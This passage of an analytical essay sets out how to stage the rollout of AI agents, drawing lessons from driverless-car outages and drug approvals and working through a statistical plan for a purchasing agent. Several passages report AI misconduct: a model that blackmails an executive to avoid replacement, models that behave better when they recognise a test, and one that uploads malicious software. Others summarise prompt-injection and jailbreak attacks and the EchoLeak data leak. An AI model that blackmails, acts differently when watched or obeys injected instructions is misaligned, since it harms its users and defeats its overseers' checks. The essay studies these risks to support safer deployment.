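Approval also makes the missing evidence harder to collect. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and a company that is already selling the drug has less reason to finish the trial quickly. The regulator's judgement can also lapse. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a later report from the HHS inspector general, examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about three. Two are now off the market, and the trial for the third is late.

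The FDA has since tightened the process. In 2025 guidance, it said that a confirmatory trial should already be enrolling patients before it grants accelerated approval, according to the trade publication GeneOnline. Withdrawals continue, and IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that summarises FDA records, lists three cancer uses approved in 2020 and withdrawn between April and June 2026. Two of them were for the drug Tazverik, withdrawn after its confirmatory trial revealed a safety problem.

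*Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that doctors prescribed several cancer drugs less after a confirmatory trial failed, even though the drugs were still on sale for other uses. Doctors can respond this way only if someone finishes the trial.

A developer that widens an agent's permissions on early evidence can avoid the worst of these problems by planning the follow-up first. Suppose it wants to let an agent issue refunds without approval after a promising month. Before granting the permission, it can randomly choose a tenth of its customers to keep the old approval step for three more months as a comparison group. It can also set the new permission to expire at the end of that period unless the comparison shows no increase in wrong refunds. The agent would then lose the permission during any dispute over the results,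 whereas the drug Makena stayed on sale while its maker and the FDA argued.

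## Where software agents differ from cars and drugs

A comparison group is useful only if the early stage resembles the later ones. Staging makes several assumptions about that resemblance, and AI agents meet them less well than cars or drugs do.

| Assumption | Driverless cars | Drugs | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays in the market where it arises | True | True, except that resistance to antibiotics spreads | False for agents that use the open web |
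| Failures are independent | False for bad updates and lost connections | True, except for a contaminated batch | False, sometimes for every customer at once |
| Nobody adapts to the system | Mostly true | True, except for microbes | False wherever attackers can profit |
| Small-scale behaviour predicts large-scale behaviour | False in some emergencies | Mostly true | False in some experiments |
| Observation does not change behaviour | Mostly true | Mostly true | Doubtful |

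### Harm that crosses borders

An agent's mistakes can reach places where it has no users. For example, an invented murder tip reached the Philadelphia police from one of Anthropic's own tests, which had no customers.

Such spillovers also distort comparisons between markets. Suppose two countries each have 100 mistaken refund claims a week, and a developer launches an agent in one of them. The agent adds 25 claims a week there and 15 in the other country, where its users also shop. The developer compares 125 claims with 115 and concludes that the agent adds ten a week, when it adds 40 across both countries.

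The problem is slight for an agent that works only inside one company's accounts and severe for one that can write to strangers. A developer can reduce it by limiting where the agent acts as well as where its users live. In the first stage, the agent might send messages and submit forms only to organisations that have agreed to take part. The developer could then let the agent deal with only a random half of those organisations and compare the two halves. The product would be less useful to customers for a while, but the developer would know who was exposed.

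### Faults that every customer shares

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the streets of Wuhan at about the same time. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some stalled on elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Calls to the police began at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure", Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

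According to a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and each then followed its instructions to stop. Baidu had not disclosed the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A similar but smaller stoppage happened in 2023, when about ten Cruise taxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) includes that case in a review of harm caused by cars that stopped as a precaution.

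Counts of ordinary breakdowns can't be used to predict many cars stopping at once. If each of 1,000 cars independently had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down on a given evening, about ten would do so on average, and 100 practically never would. But a lost connection can stop them all. After the Baidu outage, China suspended new permits nationwide, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Permits resumed in July, and Baidu's Apollo Go returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection safely with their own software.

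Agents built on one hosted model share its updates and often the same payment network, so the number of tasks they complete is a poor measure of how well they have been tested against a shared fault. If an agent completes a million tasks in a month when the payment network never fails, those tasks don't test how it responds to a network failure. The developer can test this by deliberately cutting the connection during a test run. Netflix has used this method for years through Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off its servers at random.

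Shared models also weaken automated checking. Reid and colleagues use the term *monoculture collapse* for failures in which agents built on similar models all mishandle the same input. Suppose an agent makes one bad payment in every 1,000 payments and a separate reviewer misses one bad payment in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a bad payment gets through once in every 100,000 payments. But a reviewer built on the same model might miss half of the agent's mistakes, letting a bad payment through once in every 2,000. A different model or a fixed rule makes a better reviewer, and planted mistakes can show how often the reviewer misses the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

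A canary release limits how far a bad update can spread, but it does not help with a fault that the old and new versions share. California's freeway ban applied only in that state, but Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). That was sensible because the fault probably existed in the whole fleet.

### Attackers who learn from the first market

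With minor exceptions, roads do not become more hostile when a driverless taxi company expands to a second city. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car, and they spread the method online. Criminals have a much stronger reason to study a software agent that can spend money, and they can practise on it in the first market before it reaches others.

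Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much practice helps attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks* (requests worded to make a model break its rules). The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences. New attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

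A low rate of successful attacks in a pilot may not last, because attackers can copy what works. In a pilot of 100,000 tasks, an agent might meet ten hostile web pages and obey one. If attackers copy the page that worked, and the copies succeed 90 per cent of the time, the same agent will obey nine out of ten hostile pages in a second market of the same size. If the success also attracts ten times as many hostile pages, it will obey 90.

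Before each gate, a developer can pay skilled attackers to study the current defences and keep changing their methods until they succeed or run out of time. This gives a better estimate than the pilot of how often later attacks will succeed, though real attackers may have more time and money. Limits that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as a cap on payments, protect customers even when an attack works. Shared software is an advantage here because one fix can reach every market on the same day. A slow rollout helps only if the developer blocks attacks faster than criminals copy them.

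### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a remote worker a request and waits for confirmation before it goes.

Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but from about 5 p.m. the cars sent requests faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion.

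Waymo (2026) later gave the figures to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

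The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and says the true number was probably much higher because staff were too busy to record everything. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

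Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., probably because cancelling new rides did not clear the cars already in the road.

Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but its evidence about power cuts came from a few smaller outages. The failure also occurred in the support system rather than in any one car. Koopman blamed the company's management of its operations, not the driving software. With a small fleet, the same rule would have produced few enough requests for staff to answer easily.

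An agent that asks people for approval could fail in the same way. Suppose 20 reviewers can each handle 30 requests an hour, or 600 in total. The agent does 10,000 tasks an hour and normally asks for approval on 1 per cent of them, so the reviewers get 100 requests an hour. Then a bank changes its website, and the agent starts asking for approval on 10 per cent of its tasks. Reviewers now get 1,000 requests an hour. After three hours, 1,200 are waiting, and a new request will take two hours to reach a reviewer. In a pilot of 1,000 tasks an hour with the same reviewers, the same change would have produced 100 requests an hour and no delay.

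Before expanding to the next stage, the developer can send reviewers as many requests as it expects in a bad hour at that stage. It should also decide what the agent does when no reviewer answers, since waiting may block other work.

After the power cut, Waymo added an internal alert that warns staff when cars' requests for help with dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Staff can now also mark a blacked-out area so that cars there ask for help less often. The company said it had improved staffing for emergencies, but at a hearing in March 2026 it would not say by how much. It had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). From July 2026, a state law requires operators of driverless cars to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

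Those changes mostly address dark traffic lights, but other conditions can also stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes the mayor's letter to the state: "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets and several cars got stuck. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Reducing the fleet in advance limits how many cars can stall, whatever the cause. San Francisco wants the state to go further and make emergency requirements stricter as fleets grow.

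### Agents that affect one another

Large numbers of agents may also fail because of how they respond to one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three AI models in games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all players do. In one game, the players share a resource they can exhaust, like a fishery. Strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite held up in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones, so a small pilot would not have revealed the problem.

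*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports a study in which four agents each chose whether to use a resource with room for two. If all four had flipped a coin, they would have overloaded it 31 per cent of the time. Smaller models overloaded it 54 per cent of the time and larger ones 72.5 per cent. The study suggests that more capable models may make more similar choices. The overload rate alone cannot establish this, because four independent agents that each chose the resource three-quarters of the time would overload it about 74 per cent of the time.

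*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) is more encouraging about small pilots. Its agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. They treated two alerts much the same when working alone but very differently once they could influence one another. The researchers then added agents that always argued for dismissal, and measurements made before that attack predicted how larger populations would respond to it. A pilot may therefore be able to forecast some group failures, but only if its agents interact as they will after release.

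These games are much simpler than office work, so nobody knows how often an ordinary deployment would fail in these ways. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) used a more realistic setting, asking twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, file storage and a shared chat server. A developer could run the same exercise before each gate. It could find failures that nobody had thought to count, but it would not measure how often failures occur.

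### Models that behave differently under observation

Early stages usually have the closest supervision, which is a problem if supervision changes behaviour. Cars have had this problem too. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On ordinary roads, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it.

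Models can often recognise those signs. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of tests and of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as the likelier test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that planned to replace it, and gave it the means to blackmail an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test, but the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Schoen and colleagues provide better evidence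 of cause in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), because they changed how far models recognised a test in their reasoning. They found that greater recognition led to fewer covert rule violations.

A model may also behave worse because it mistakes a real situation for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did when it uploaded malicious software to a public repository.

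Suppose an agent breaks a serious rule once in 100,000 tasks when it recognises that it is being closely observed, and 100 times in 100,000 when it does not. If it recognises observation in 95 per cent of pilot tasks, the pilot will record about six violations per 100,000. If that share falls to 10 per cent after release, the rate will rise to about 90, and a longer pilot would not have corrected the underestimate.

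A developer can test whether an agent behaves better when monitored by telling it, in a random half of its tasks, that someone will review its work. If violations are rarer in that half, the pilot's record is probably too favourable. If there is no difference, the agent may still be responding to other signs of monitoring. A simpler remedy is to continue the same monitoring after release, which leaves less of a difference for the agent to recognise. However, monitoring costs more as volume grows, and developers are then most tempted to reduce it.

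### What is easier with agents, and where rollback stops

Agents have advantages over cars and drugs, including complete logs and easy random assignment, though a log rarely records how an agent's email affected the stranger who received it. Developers can also withdraw a dangerous agent faster. If its model is *hosted*, meaning it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it from every customer within minutes.

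But a rollback affects only what the agent does next. It cannot unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. If the agent has saved a mistaken rule in its memory or in a customer's files, the restored version may follow that rule too. Halting an agent can also cause harm, as it did with the stalled taxis. If an agent is halted after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, a clerk may pay again. A developer should therefore rehearse the halt before launch by switching the agent off during a batch of test tasks and checking what it leaves half done.

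Rollback is impossible with an *open-weight* model, because the developer has published the files needed to run it. Anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards with further training and use it without sending logs to the developer. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and looked for misuse along the way. It could have cancelled the remaining releases but not recalled a model it had already published. It is safer to offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the files only if that stage goes well.

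### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general version of staging *iterative deployment*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making later systems safer. The company also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says that OpenAI expects AI to improve continuously, so the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system".

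San Francisco's power cut supports part of this argument. A precaution that had worked for years became a hazard in a large fleet, and Waymo changed it only after seeing it fail. The harm included a delayed ambulance, and the people affected had not chosen to take part in the deployment.

Some failures, however, would leave nobody able to learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that with threats to humanity's survival "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first attempt to run a dangerously capable system has to succeed, because a failure would kill everyone. Smaller harms, such as a death or the publication of a dangerous model's files, can also be irreversible.

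Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. OpenAI answers that it would change its method as the stakes rise. Altman accepts in his essay that the risks of deployment could come to outweigh its benefits, and the 2025 statement allows for secure testing and access limited to trusted users. Anthropic similarly restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

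The case for iterative deployment depends largely on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. They probably do for problems such as misread invoices and overloaded reviewers, so the case is strong there. It is much weaker for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, a good early record becomes less informative as the possible harm grows.

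Protection against irreversible harm must work before the first failure. A developer can withhold permission for a dangerous action and count how often the agent proposes it, as with rejected payments. The agent may notice the block and behave differently once it is removed, so a clean record is a reason to consider granting permission but is not enough to justify it.

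## A worked rollout plan for an AI agent

Suppose a developer is ready to release an agent that reads a firm's email and buys what its staff ask for. The agent, the firms and the results below are invented. A task covers one purchase request, from the email to the payment.

The harm to track is an unauthorised payment above $1,000, which is one that nobody with authority at the firm requested. The developer will tolerate one such payment per 100,000 tasks. A *case* is any such payment that the agent makes or tries to make, even if a clerk or a spending limit stops it. Blocked attempts count because the agent would otherwise look safer than it is when clerks are careful.

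Tests before launch cannot establish a failure rate this low. The largest public set of harmful test prompts reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has 2,100 prompts. A model that passed all 2,100 could still fail once in 701 prompts, about 140 times the rate tolerated here.

### The four stages

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 in 20 days | 100,000 in 50 days | 1 million in 100 days | 10 million in 100 days |
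| Countries | Australia | Australia and New Zealand | 5 | 20 |
| Firms | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Payments the agent may make alone | None | Up to $1,500 to known accounts | Up to $3,000 to known accounts | Up to $5,000 to known accounts and $1,500 to new ones |
| Daily limit per firm on those payments | $0 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |

A clerk at the firm approves all other payments. An account counts as known only if the firm has paid that bank account number before. A matching supplier name isn't enough, because a fraudster can easily copy it. The developer expands only to countries where its staff can read the main language and its lawyers have settled who pays for a mistake. Each gate changes several things at once, which saves months but makes it harder to tell which change caused a bad result.

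The next table shows what each stage can establish. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Stage | Cases expected at the tolerated rate | Chance of at least one case at ten times that rate | Upper bound from a clean stage, per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 63% | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 100 | over 99.9% | 0.03 |

If the agent's true rate is ten times what the developer can accept, stage 1 will miss the problem more than a third of the time. Stage 2 will almost certainly detect it, but even if stage 2 produces no cases, the true rate could still be three times the tolerated one. Bounding the rate at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without a case. The first two stages together have only 110,000 tasks, so the developer can't establish that bound until stage 3.

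Under the growth rule, a clean stage could be followed by up to 30 cases in a stage ten times as large. Given the limits on unattended payments, those cases could cost up to $45,000 in stage 2, $90,000 in stage 3 and $150,000 in stage 4. The developer sets aside each sum before opening the gate to that stage.

### Rules written before launch

| Stage | Pause at | Firms confirm payments above $1,000 within | Gate | Who opens the gate |
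|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 1st case | 7 days | No cases | Head of safety |
| 2 | The 3rd case | 7 days | At most 1 case | Safety board |
| 3 | The 4th case within 50,000 tasks, 7th within 200,000, 12th within 500,000 or 20th within 1 million | 3 days | At most 4 cases | Safety board and an outside auditor |
| 4 | The 5th case within 100,000 tasks, 21st within 1 million, 72nd within 5 million or 130th within 10 million | 1 day | At most 83 cases, for permanent use | Safety board and an outside auditor |

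The pause limits in stages 3 and 4 are points on a MaxSPRT boundary, so the developer can check after every case. The smaller stages need only a fixed count. An agent exactly at the tolerated rate would have about a 10 per cent chance of a false pause in stage 1, 8 per cent in stage 2 and at most 5 per cent in each of the others. Its chance of at least one false pause over the whole plan would be roughly one in four.

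Another halt rule depends on the cause of a case. If the agent obeys a stranger's instructions, or if two cases have the same cause, the engineer on duty stops unattended payments in every country without needing anyone's permission. Only the safety board can restore them, and none of its members are responsible for sales.

The reporting deadline gets shorter at each stage because more cases can occur during the same delay as volume grows. At ten times the tolerated rate, the agent would produce one case every five days in stage 2, one a day in stage 3 and ten a day in stage 4, so about 1.4, 3 and 10 further cases would occur before the deadline. Each firm's bookkeeper receives a list of payments above $1,000 and must confirm or dispute every one. No gate opens until the bookkeepers have answered for every listed payment.

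The stage 3 gate is strict, allowing at most four cases in a million tasks. Four cases give an upper bound of 0.92 per 100,000, just below the tolerated rate, and a fifth would push the bound above it. An agent exactly at the tolerated rate would pass only 3 per cent of the time, one at half that rate 44 per cent, and one at a fifth of it 95 per cent. A developer who expects an agent to be only slightly better than the tolerated rate should therefore plan a longer stage 3.

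### A clean record

In the first history, the agent has no cases in stages 1 to 3. After stage 1 the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000, but the head of safety opens the gate because the developer can afford to lose $45,000. After stage 2 the bound is 3 per 100,000, and the board accepts a possible loss of $90,000.

On day 30 of stage 3, the agent reaches 300,000 clean tasks and the bound meets the target. The developer still finishes the stage, partly because it includes three new countries and 4,500 new firms. When the stage ends, the bound is 0.3 per 100,000. The board and the auditor can open stage 4 about 187 days after launch, including the waits for bookkeepers.

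They should first check that the bookkeepers are reporting cases. Even an agent at a fifth of the tolerated rate would have only an 11 per cent chance of completing 1.11 million tasks without a case, so a record with none may mean that cases are going unreported. To test this, the auditor adds 60 false payments to the bookkeepers' lists. If the bookkeepers dispute all 60, they probably miss no more than 5 per cent of cases. If they dispute only 45, they are catching about three-quarters, and the upper bound on the case rate rises from 0.3 to about 0.4, which is still low enough to open the gate.

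### Two payments in the second stage

In the second history, stage 1 has no incidents, but the agent makes two unauthorised payments in stage 2, on days 20 and 49. Both times it pays for an order that a manager has cancelled in a later email.

Two cases are weak evidence that the rate is too high, because at the tolerated rate chance would produce two or more in 100,000 tasks 26 per cent of the time. They are good evidence that the rate is not disastrously high, because an agent at ten times the tolerated rate would have two or fewer only 0.3 per cent of the time. The count is below the pause limit of three, but the cases share a cause, so the engineer withdraws the agent's permission to make unattended payments on day 49.

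The rollout would not have passed the gate even if the causes had been different. The upper bound on the rate is 6.3 per 100,000, so stage 3 could lead to 63 cases and cost $189,000, about twice what the developer had planned to set aside.

The developer changes the agent so that it rereads the whole email thread before paying, then replays 500 saved tasks that involve cancelled orders. The old version made this mistake about once in 50,000 tasks, so showing that the fix has helped takes 150,000 tasks without a repeat. The board therefore orders a second attempt at stage 2 with that many tasks, which takes 75 days. A single repeat of the cancelled-order mistake would end the attempt, and the gate still allows only one case of any other kind.

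The plan allows only one retry, because each retry gives a bad agent another chance to pass. An agent at three times the tolerated rate has a 20 per cent chance of passing stage 2 on the first attempt. The retry, which is longer, raises its total chance to about 25 per cent.

### A model update midway through the third stage

In the third history, the agent has no cases in the first 500,000 tasks of stage 3. The developer then wants to replace the underlying model with a newer one.

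The developer first runs the new model in *shadow mode*, where it reads the same emails as the old model and proposes payments but cannot make them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends this step before any live trial. Staff examine every proposal that differs from what the firm confirmed. Over five days, the new model processes 50,000 tasks with no cases. If its true rate were ten times the tolerated rate, there would have been a 99 per cent chance of at least one case, so the developer makes the switch.

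The new model then has three cases in the next 500,000 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 1.55 per 100,000. Counting both models together would give three cases in a million tasks and a bound of 0.78, which would open the gate, but stage 4 would run on the new model.

This does not prove that the new model is worse. If the two models had the same rate, all three cases would fall in the second half one time in eight. Shadow mode could easily have missed the difference, because at the rate estimated from the three cases, 0.6 per 100,000 tasks, there was only a 26 per cent chance of a case appearing in 50,000 tasks.

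The plan restarts the task count when the model changes, so the new model must complete a million tasks of its own. It could have only one more case in its remaining 500,000 tasks, and at a rate of 0.6 per 100,000 it would have a 20 per cent chance of staying within that limit. The board instead restores the old model, which must complete another 500,000 tasks with no more than four cases. At a fifth of the tolerated rate, the old model would have a more than 99 per cent chance of meeting that requirement. The new model returns to shadow mode while engineers study its three mistakes.

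*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for banks, suggests sorting updates more finely, into changes that void the evidence about an agent, changes that need partial retesting, and changes that have no effect. Here the new model voids the count of cases but not the record of the daily spending limit, and the auditor repeats the test of the bookkeepers, this time using mistakes like the new model's.

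### How published proposals compare

Like this plan, most published proposals begin with an agent that can do little alone. *CAGE-1* (2026) describes five levels of readiness, from a sandbox with no access to real systems to an agent that completes approved workflows under continuous monitoring. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) has four levels named after jobs. An "Intern" only reads and reports, a "Junior" needs approval for every action, a "Senior" acts and then notifies someone, and a "Principal" works alone within its domain.

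Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends expanding a rollout by users, tools and connected systems, with no mention of countries. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of GovTech, the state technology agency, which introduced coding agents in October 2025. GovTech began with its own employees, on low-risk systems, and barred the agents from connecting to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies and will then include contractors. The purchasing agent's developer could likewise drop the country limits and lose little of the plan's protection, provided it could handle complaints and legal claims in every country.

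Several proposals also make it easier to withdraw a permission than to grant one. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy in a skill only when there is evidence of its competence and a person has recorded their approval, but it loses that autonomy automatically if its work gets worse. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows an agent to be demoted faster than it is promoted, and suggests staged limits on the value of an agent's actions.

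The proposals' numerical criteria are weaker. Cloud Security Alliance requires at least two, four and eight weeks before successive promotions, accuracy above 95 and then 99 per cent, and no critical incidents, but it sets no minimum number of tasks. An agent that does ten tasks a day completes 560 in eight weeks, so a clean record would still be consistent with a critical failure rate as high as one in 187 tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record would be one in 187,000. The accuracy thresholds do not solve this, because an agent that is wrong in 1 per cent of its actions could make unauthorised payments at up to 1,000 times the rate this plan tolerates.

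*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has the same problem. One of its milestones is 30 days with no action outside the authorised route, however many actions the agents take in that time.

Qi and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of a limit on catastrophic events in simulation, which is 100 times the rate tolerated here. For the live trial that follows, they ask only for a "low anomaly rate". Lonkar explains in more detail how to contain a live trial, by limiting users, tools, number of actions and budget, and by naming an authority who can stop it. But each organisation has to choose its own criteria for passing.

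*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) is the closest match in method. It calculates the number of clean runs needed from the failure rate an operator will tolerate, which gives 29 runs at a tolerance of 10 per cent, 149 at 2 per cent and 598 at 0.5 per cent. It also shows that if every rejection resets the count to zero, an agent whose failure rate equals the tolerance will need far more approvals than this, about 965 on average at 2 per cent. By the same calculation, the purchasing agent would need 300,000 clean runs in a row, which would take 1.9 million approvals on average. No firm's clerks could review that many payments carefully, so the evidence for a rate this low has to come mostly from unattended payments under a spending limit.

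Taneja and Weber also acknowledge that a run of approved actions cannot establish how often the agent would fail without a reviewer. Counting rejected proposals as cases only partly solves this problem.

The numbers are missing partly because nobody has agreed how much testing is enough. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted standard and say that teams set acceptable failure rates project by project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting agents. A general framework cannot set one acceptable failure rate for both a bank and a florist, but it could require each to write down a rate, the number of tasks needed to test it and the number of failures that would block the next stage.

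### Failures the plan would miss

The plan counts only payments above $1,000. If the agent overpaid by $20 on one order in ten, firms would lose $2 million in stage 3 without a single counted case. By comparison, the ten large payments that the developer tolerates in that stage would cost at most $30,000. A thief could also stay below the threshold by asking for six payments of $900 over a few days. The developer should therefore track the total value of disputed payments as well as the number of large ones.

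The plan also doesn't count harm that involves no payment, such as an agent revealing what is in the email it reads. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it, but a similar flaw in the purchasing agent could leak a firm's contracts even if the agent made every payment correctly.

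Losses from a large attack could far exceed the sum set aside. Suppose someone sends the same hostile email to all 50,000 firms in stage 4 overnight, and the agent obeys it at one firm in ten. It would make 5,000 payments of up to $1,500 to a new account and lose as much as $7.5 million, 50 times that sum. Bookkeepers would not see the payments until morning. Hsu and colleagues warn that keeping separate records for each agent can also miss a fault in the platform the agents share. A better defence is to hold all payments to a new account when more than a few firms start paying it on the same day.

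The schedule also leaves part of the year untested. An agent launched on 1 February with a clean record would finish stage 4 in mid-November. It would have handled 11 million tasks, but none in December, when some firms rush to spend what is left of their budgets and many clerks are on holiday. The developer could keep the stage 4 limits until the agent has worked through a full year.

The plan would also miss a fraud convincing enough to fool both the agent and the bookkeeper. If a forged invoice matches a real order, the firm will confirm the payment and nobody will report the fraud. The 60 false entries do not test for this unless they are equally convincing. The real supplier will eventually complain that it hasn't been paid, perhaps months later. The developer should therefore keep the logs long enough to trace the payment and count the fraud in the stage when it happened.
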